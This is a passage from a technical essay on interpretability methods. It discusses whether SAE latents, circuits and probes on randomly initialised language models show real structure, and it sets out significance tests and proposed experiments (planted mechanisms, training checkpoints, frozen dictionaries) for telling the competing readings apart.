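The method used to remove a connection can also affect the result. One method replaces the connection's activation with the activation from a similar sentence. Removing the circuit for years or indirect objects this way did more damage than removing everything. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros. When an intervention appears to confirm a circuit, part of its effect may therefore come from the replacement.

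These tests compare parts of one trained network with each other, so they can't show whether a circuit depends on training. But the faithfulness measure compares the circuit with the full model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct, so one could also use it on a random network.

### A random network has behaviour to predict

The best argument for the second reading is that a random network computes a function even though it has no skill, and an explanation of that function can be right or wrong.

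The earlier neuron with arbitrary weights computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$, where $a$ is 1 if a sentence contains "rain" and $b$ is 1 if it contains "snow". For a sentence with both words, its value is 0. If we set $b$ to 0, the value rises to 2. The explanation "active on rain without snow" predicts this change, but "inactive when snow is absent" predicts that the value stays at 0. The first explanation is therefore clearly better, even though nobody trained the weights.

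Loss recovered can't measure this, since it is meaningless for a random network. Instead, one can measure changes in the next layer. Let $g$ be the function that the next layer computes, $h$ the original activation and $h'$ the activation after an intervention. The actual change is $\Delta = g(h') - g(h)$. If the explanation predicts a change of $\hat\Delta$, one possible score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta\rVert^2}.$$

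The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an explanation that always predicts no change. In the example, the actual change is 2, so an explanation that predicts 2 scores 1. The denominator is the size of the network's response, so unlike the denominator in loss recovered, it is close to zero in a random network only if the interventions do nothing. One could also compare the predictions with the network's final outputs, whether or not those outputs are good English.

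The prediction must come from the explanation. If researchers ran the network on the changed activation and used its output as the prediction, even a worthless explanation would score 1.

Neither Heap and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues tested explanations this way in their experiments on random language models. Sutter and colleagues did intervene on random networks, but scored the results against an algorithm for a task those networks can't do. We therefore don't know whether the SAE latents from random Pythia models predict anything about how those models respond to changes.

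In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer random network, the latents failed a related test because the text that activated them had no connection to the next tokens they promoted. Each latent still promotes a definite set of tokens, and listing those tokens would describe its effect correctly, although the list would be uninteresting.

If the explanations predicted the network's own behaviour well, that would support the second reading's claim that the tool had found something real, but it wouldn't show that the structure was learned. It would also matter which latents did well, because predicting that the "Stark" token continues along the residual stream is much easier than predicting what the layers do with it.

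### Could the explanation have failed?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a check on an explanation should be independent of the explanation and able to refute it. This standard helps to sort these tests.

Their example of a good check is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first activated a feature for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This probably wouldn't have happened if the analysis had been wrong. The check isn't fully independent, because the features belonged to a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate Haiku. But the original model produced the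 answers, so a bad imitation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

The paper mainly criticizes a method that turns an activation into an English description and then uses a second network to rebuild the activation from the description. The method counts as successful if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, a mistake that a reconstruction test would not reveal.

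Šekrst and Geld are also cautious about what interventions show. In one experiment, the description of an activation indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In a similar experiment about rewards for even numbers, changing the description also changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief, because an instruction or a tendency towards a certain output could have the same effect.

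Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores fall short of this standard. They trained the alignment map to make the swaps agree with the algorithm, so the check wasn't independent of the explanation. With a flexible enough map, a false algorithm could pass as easily as a true one. The explanation failed a better check, which tested the map on new names.

An auto-interpretability score can refute a description of when a latent is active, but not a claim about what the latent does, because the test never changes the latent.

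### One true explanation or several useful ones

Interventions can rule out explanations, but people disagree about whether only one should remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes much of the search for mechanisms in neural networks as a form of scientific realism, the view that there is one true explanatory algorithm to discover.

A realist can reply to the XOR result that a true account exists and that richer interventions will find it. Suppose a network has two copies of the same mechanism, each sufficient on its own. Removing either copy changes nothing, and each looks like a complete explanation. Removing both makes the network fail, and the correct explanation is that it has a main mechanism and a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and also recommends more targeted interventions for it.

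This answer is convincing for some of the 85 circuits, but less so for the rival algorithms, which had already passed every swap. Distinguishing those algorithms would take other interventions, and the number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of neurons. Six neurons have only 64 subsets to switch off, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has far too many to try. Méloux and colleagues also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network were related in this way, no intervention could distinguish them.

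This needn't matter to a pragmatist, who judges an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network. By that standard, several explanations can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute about alignment maps. Critics had shown that a swap can work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders answered that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model, which was their only requirement.

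Random networks are a problem for the simplest version of this view, which requires only control over familiar cases. Sutter and colleagues' map gives excellent control over a random Pythia model and can make it produce the right name on demand. A pragmatist who required nothing more would have to accept that an algorithm the model doesn't follow explains it well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes the pragmatic side, avoids this by also requiring an explanation to generalize to new interventions and withstand noise.

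Realists and pragmatists therefore both have reason to test explanations on interventions that were not used to find them. If several explanations pass, a realist has to keep looking for a test that separates them, while a pragmatist can use whichever is most convenient. Choosing by convenience is reasonable for correcting a known error in familiar conditions. It is riskier for a safety team that wants to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, because explanations whose predictions have agreed on every test so far could differ there.

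## Experiments that would tell the readings apart

Under all three readings, explanations of random networks can score well, but each reading gives a different reason. An experiment can distinguish between them only if they predict different results. Scores also vary from one random network to another, so the experimenter has to decide whether a trained network's better score reflects more than that variation.

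### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and gets a score $T$, then applies it in the same way to $B$ random networks and gets scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T)}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the $B$ random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. That is the smallest p-value the test can give. It is 0.5 with one random network, 0.048 with 20 and 0.0099 with 100.

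Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained network scores 0.90, twenty random networks score close to 0.85, and guessing gives 0.50. No random network reaches 0.90, so $p = 1/21 = 0.048$, just under the usual 5% threshold. But the random networks beat guessing by about 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the trained network, so almost 90% of the gain appears without training. The p-value doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the ranking. A trained score of 0.86 would give the same 0.048 if every random network scored below it. A paper therefore also needs to report the size of the gap between the trained and random networks.

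The test in *The Dead Salmons* has been run on probes in three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In one, linear probes used BERT's activations to classify the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. At the 5% threshold, this means at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one.

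That result is surprising for a model as capable as BERT, and the probes may partly explain it. Each probe learned from 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier of that size can fit almost any labelling of 900 points, so a probe could memorize its examples whichever network they came from. Training the probes on more sentences might have shown a clearer difference between the networks. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers.

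In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained token embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after all the random layers. The trained layers improved the prediction slightly and ended about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Pythia's layers had evidently learned some geography, but most of the location information was already in the token embeddings.

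BERT has 12 layers, and testing each one separately raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. With the standard correction for multiple tests, a layer would need a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer needs fewer random networks, because it is a single test.

The computing time is harder to avoid for SAEs because every random network needs a new one. *The Dead Salmons* argues that such tests take little compute because the network under study needs no retraining, but SAE training takes 70 hours for one version of Pythia-6.9B. At that rate, the 19 random networks needed to reach 5% significance would take 55 days on one graphics processor. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds, and only for Pythia-70M. Even if all five were separate random networks, the smallest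 possible p-value would be 0.17, so their comparison could have missed a small but real advantage of training.

### Choosing what to randomize

A network with random weights throughout is only one possible null model. *The Dead Salmons* lists several, which answer different questions.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| New weights everywhere | The text and the architecture | Does the result depend on training at all? |
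| New weights in one block | Training in all the other blocks | Does this block contribute to the result? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Do the activations predict the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Did the result appear later in training? |

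The wrong control can make the test useless. One can adapt an SAE to a rotation of the network without changing any of its scores, so comparing scores between the original and rotated networks should show no difference, however much the original has learned. Shuffled labels can produce a difference even when the network has learned nothing. A probe on a random BERT can score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones, because the real labels are related to the words in the sentence.

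Even if the null model has new weights everywhere, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive for up to one random network in 20. *The Dead Salmons* therefore slightly overstates its case when it says that no false discoveries of this kind can remain with such a null model.

For circuits, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested search algorithms on "reset networks", which have the original weights in a different order within each layer's attention matrices and bias terms. The algorithms searched these networks for circuits that reproduce the original network's outputs. A reset network can't do the original task, so an algorithm that succeeded would probably also invent parts of circuits in ordinary use. The paper reports that the algorithms did worse on the reset networks. This counts against the claim that they would find a circuit in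 anything, but it doesn't show that they found nothing in the reset networks.

None of these tests can decide between the readings alone. The following designs combine published experiments with proposals for extending them.

### Planting a mechanism

When a tool finds nothing in an ordinary network, researchers can't be sure there was anything to find, so they have built networks with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformers that run them. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit, which makes their weights and activations more like those of ordinary trained networks.

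Training a mechanism into a network often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench by the same method. Twenty-one of the transformers didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile in time, which left eight. A researcher who didn't test the transformers on new inputs would blame the tool for failing to find mechanisms that the networks didn't contain.

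These networks are good tests of whether a tool can find a mechanism, but each one is built around that mechanism. Planting the mechanism in an otherwise random transformer would be a more relevant test, because the tool would also encounter all the structure that random weights pass on.

For example, the mechanism could respond to "bank" only if "river" came earlier in the text. Let $p$ be 1 if the current token is "bank" and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be 1 if an attention head has found "river" among the earlier tokens and 0 otherwise. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$ outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. It adds a chosen direction to the residual stream with strength $s$, so the researcher knows when the mechanism is active, which direction it uses and what it does.

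The experiment repeats this with new random weights and different values of $s$, including zero. If the tool finds convincing patterns in anything, it will report a river-bank latent about as often when $s$ is zero as at full strength. If it reports real structure, it will rarely report that latent at zero and will do so more often as $s$ grows, while its other latents will still follow single words. If the scores are at fault, the average auto-interpretability score will stay about the same whether or not the tool finds the mechanism.

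That last prediction is too easy to fulfil if only one mechanism is planted. A sample of 100 latents from an SAE with 262,144 has a 0.04% chance of including the latent for that mechanism, so even a perfect metric would almost certainly miss the change. A fair test would need several hundred planted mechanisms and an SAE with a few thousand latents.

The mechanism also has to be common and strong enough for an SAE to learn it. If it is active on one token in 10,000 and adds a vector as long as a typical activation, it accounts for about 0.01% of the variance. An SAE that left it out would reconstruct the activations almost as accurately, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs do tend to miss rare features. Missing this mechanism would be a limitation, but it would not show that the latents the SAE does find are false.

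### The same embeddings with different random layers

A second experiment tests whether explanations of random networks depend on the particular weights. Researchers would train an SAE on each of several random networks with the same embeddings but different random layers, then check which latents recur.

The latents' directions are a poor basis for this comparison, because each network's layers add different updates to the residual stream. It is better to run the same text through both networks and compare when the latents are active. For latent $i$ in network A, the best match in network B has the correlation

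$$m_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\!\left(z_i^A,\,z_j^B\right).$$

Two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features if they start from different random points, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that Biderman and colleagues cite. Shi and colleagues describe the same instability in a type of SAE trained only to preserve the model's output. Researchers therefore have to measure how many latents recur across SAEs trained on one network before they measure how many recur across networks.

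Suppose 60% of latents recur when we train a second SAE on the same random network. If 55% also recur in a network with different random layers, nearly all the stable latents come from the text, embeddings and architecture that the networks share. If only 10% do, most of the stable latents depend on the particular weights. Drawing new embeddings as well would show how much of the agreement came from the embeddings.

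If the tools are unreliable, few latents should recur even within one network. If they report real structure, many should recur within a network, and those that respond to single words should also recur across networks. Others may recur only in their own network, because random weights can create structure too. If the scores are at fault, latents that never recur will score as well as those that do.

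*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) is the closest published experiment. It trained SAEs on toy networks with known features, and in every network the latents matched the features better than the neurons did. As a control, it measured alignment using SAEs with random weights, because having many sparse latents can by itself improve a match. The proposed experiment needs the same control, since $m_i$ is the best of many thousands of correlations.

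The SAEs for the two networks should also start from different random directions. Otherwise, some of their latents might agree only because they started in the same directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In one type, the features that didn't correspond to a single neuron stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48.

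### Predicting what a random network will do

So far, researchers have mostly tested whether they can make a random network follow an algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did, and not whether an explanation predicts the network's own responses. An earlier example is *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for finding linear alignment maps and applied it to random networks that performed at chance on comparing two pairs of symbols. With small hidden layers, the map couldn't raise interchange-intervention accuracy at all, but accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. So even a linear map can be used to manipulate a random network if the network is wide enough.

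In the proposed experiment, the researcher removes each latent's contribution on some passages and records which latents in the next layer change, and by how much. The researcher then adds these changes to the latent's explanation and tests whether they predict the changes on new passages.

The residual stream can make a high score far too easy to get. Suppose the removed contribution has length 10, and removing it changes the next layer's update by a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The total squared change in the stream is 100 + 9 = 109. A prediction that the contribution disappears from the stream but the layer's update stays the same has a squared error of only 9, so it scores $1 - 9/109 = 0.92$. The score should therefore cover only the change in the update, where the same prediction gets 0.

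One control is to swap explanations between latents and test whether a latent's own explanation predicts its effects better than another latent's does. If the tool's explanations are empty, the correct explanation will predict no better than the swapped one. If they describe real structure, it will predict better in both random and trained networks. If the scores are unreliable, it will predict better for some latents, but their auto-interpretability scores won't distinguish them from the rest.

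A random direction would be a misleading control here. A wide random layer processes most directions in much the same way, so removing a random direction on the same passages may have effects as predictable as those of removing a latent. A latent could therefore do no better than the control and still accurately indicate when a word appears.

The experiment should also activate latents in passages where they are normally inactive, because removing them is not enough when a network has a backup mechanism. In an example from *The Dead Salmons*, a network copies an input bit to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Removing A leaves the output unchanged, so this test can't rule out a circuit containing only B. But if we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while that circuit predicts 0.

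### Following explanations through training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training, and several groups have already fitted dictionaries to them. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained separate SAEs at six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10, when the model was still close to random, to step 988,240.

With separate SAEs, it is hard to tell which latent at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this problem in dictionaries fitted to the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. An SAE trained on the final matrix failed on early ones. Thirty-two separate SAEs could each reconstruct their own checkpoint, but they needed many more active latents, and the same number did not refer to the same latent in each SAE. A dictionary covering all the checkpoints solved both problems,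 but it required separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) builds a continual series of SAEs for the same purpose.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders, which fit one set of latents to two or three checkpoints at once. It found that latents in Pythia changed from detectors of particular tokens to detectors of more abstract features, such as nouns derived from verbs. This continued even after accuracy levelled off. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, low-level and uninterpretable latents faded while grammatical ones grew stronger.

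We would expect this pattern if the tools detect what is in the network, because a network early in training represents little beyond single tokens. It also fits Heap and colleagues' finding that latents broaden with depth in trained networks but not in random ones. However, a crosscoder uses one list of latents for all its checkpoints, so it may connect largely unrelated patterns. One could measure this by fitting a crosscoder to two random networks with the same embeddings and counting how many latents appear as shared.

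A proposed sharper version of the design would use an ability that appears suddenly. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that induction heads form abruptly early in training. Researchers can date their arrival without any interpretability tool by measuring how well the model repeats earlier sequences. Before looking at any latents, they would write down what a latent for this ability should do. For example, they might predict that removing it makes the model worse at continuing repeated sequences but not at other predictions.

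An unreliable tool would report latents for continuing sequences at checkpoints where the model can't continue them yet. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps behaved like this, reaching nearly perfect accuracy even before training began. A tool that reports real structure should find single-word latents from the start, and sequence latents only once the model can continue sequences. If the average auto-interpretability score stayed flat or fell while the model gained this ability, that would be evidence against the score.

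### Trained and frozen dictionaries on both kinds of network

Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network and froze part of the SAE at random values. Putting the two ideas together gives four cases:

| | Trained dictionary | Partly frozen or random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Published (ordinary use) | Published (Korznikov and colleagues) |
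| Random network | Published (Heap and colleagues) | Apparently no published result |

The missing case, a frozen dictionary on a random network, could change how we interpret the other three. Suppose a trained dictionary scores 0.90 on a trained network and 0.87 on a random one, and a frozen dictionary scores 0.70 on the trained network. If the frozen dictionary scores 0.69 on the random network, training the dictionary adds 0.20 on the trained network and 0.18 on the random one, so most of what the dictionary learns would be available in any network. If it scores 0.86 on the random network instead, training the dictionary adds only 0.01 there, so nearly all of the benefit depends on the network having learned something.

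We can't fill in the table by combining the published numbers, because the two groups used different models, texts, types of SAE and scoring methods. One team would have to run all four cases in the same way and choose which part of the SAE to freeze. A frozen encoder is the relevant case for auto-interpretability scores, but reconstruction and causal edits also depend on the decoder.

Training the dictionary should help little on either the trained or the random network if the tools would produce good explanations of anything, and help a lot on both if the structure is real. If the scores are the problem, training the dictionary might improve the usual measures by similar amounts on both networks, but improve results on a separate test, such as reconstructing the chess board, much more on the trained network.

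One published experiment suggests how much the choice of measure matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match terms, for example in formal mathematics and across languages. It also replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same size (131,072 entries) and sparsity. Under a pre-registered rule, the paper could keep its title if the real SAE was significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary was within noise of the real SAE in at least eight, the paper would attribute the method's success to giving rare entries more weight.

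The trained SAE scored higher than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in one. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct match in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The SAE's lead was between 0.10 and 0.55 in formal mathematics, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations without any dictionary. So the trained dictionary had a large advantage when there were right answers to check against. The experiment doesn't show whether the network's training mattered. Testing that would require the same comparison on a random network.

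The frozen comparison is harder to interpret if many entries of the trained dictionary also stay close to their random starting directions, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found for transcoders. Equal scores could then mean that ordinary training changed the dictionary little, rather than that the score fails to detect what training does. Researchers should therefore report how far the entries moved.

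### Random weights of the wrong size

Most of these experiments compare trained networks with random ones, and the result can depend on how large the random weights are. For example, if each update in the earlier residual-stream calculation were a tenth as long, the cosine between the embedding and the activation after 28 layers would be 0.88 instead of 0.19, and the token would be much easier to read from the activation.

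Attention also depends on the scale of the weights. If two earlier tokens have attention scores of 0.1 and 0, the head gives them 52% and 48% of its attention. Making the query and key weights five times larger multiplies the scores by 25, and the split becomes 92% to 8%. The head now mostly copies one token instead of mixing the two almost equally, although it has learned nothing. A low p-value against networks at initialization might therefore mean only that training made the weights larger.

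Heap and colleagues used random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Reordering the trained weights, as in a reset network, preserves every individual value. But both methods change how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. In an extreme case, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 can have such a regular pattern that it stretches one direction by a factor of 4,096. After a random reordering, the largest factor would be about 128.

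A stricter null model, proposed here, would multiply each trained matrix by a random rotation on each side. This keeps the matrix's stretching factors but scrambles the directions they apply to. If a trained network still beats these random networks, the size of its weights probably doesn't explain the difference.

Networks that differ only in their random seed don't have this problem, because their weights all come from the same distribution. The result could still hold only for weights of that scale, so the experiment is worth repeating at more than one weight scale.

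### The predictions side by side

The predictions in the last two columns can both come true.

| Design | If the tools are unreliable | If they report real structure | If the scores are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mechanism | The tool "finds" it equally often at any strength, including zero | It rarely finds it at zero strength and finds it more often as strength rises | The average score stays the same whether or not the tool finds it |
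| Same embeddings, different random layers | Few latents recur, even within one network | Many recur within a network, and single-word latents recur across networks | Latents that never recur score as well as stable ones |
| Predicting the network's own responses | A latent's own explanation does no better than another's | Its own explanation does better, in random networks too | The usual scores don't show which latents predict well |
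| Training checkpoints | Latents for an ability appear before the ability does | Single-word latents come first, and others arrive with the ability | The latents change while the average score stays flat or falls |
| Trained and frozen dictionaries on both networks | Training the dictionary adds little on either network | It adds a lot on both | It adds similar amounts on the usual scores, but more on the trained network in an outside check |

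The next table separates what researchers have already run from what is only a proposal, and lists the main ways each design could mislead.

| Design | Already run | Proposal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mechanism | Compiled or trained transformers with known circuits | A mechanism planted in a random transformer | The mechanism doesn't work, or is too rare for an SAE to notice |
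| Same embeddings, different random layers | Matching SAE latents to known features in toy networks | Matching latents across random transformers | Dictionaries agree because they started from the same directions |
| Predicting the network's own responses | Fitting random networks to algorithms they don't follow | Predicting their actual responses on new passages | The residual stream makes the prediction too easy |
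| Training checkpoints | Dictionaries for single checkpoints and for several at once | Predicting when latents for a sudden ability will appear | Joint dictionaries link unrelated latents, and weight sizes change during training |
| Trained and frozen dictionaries on both networks | Three of the four cases, in separate studies | All four cases in one study | Trained dictionaries barely leave their start, or the random weights have the wrong size |
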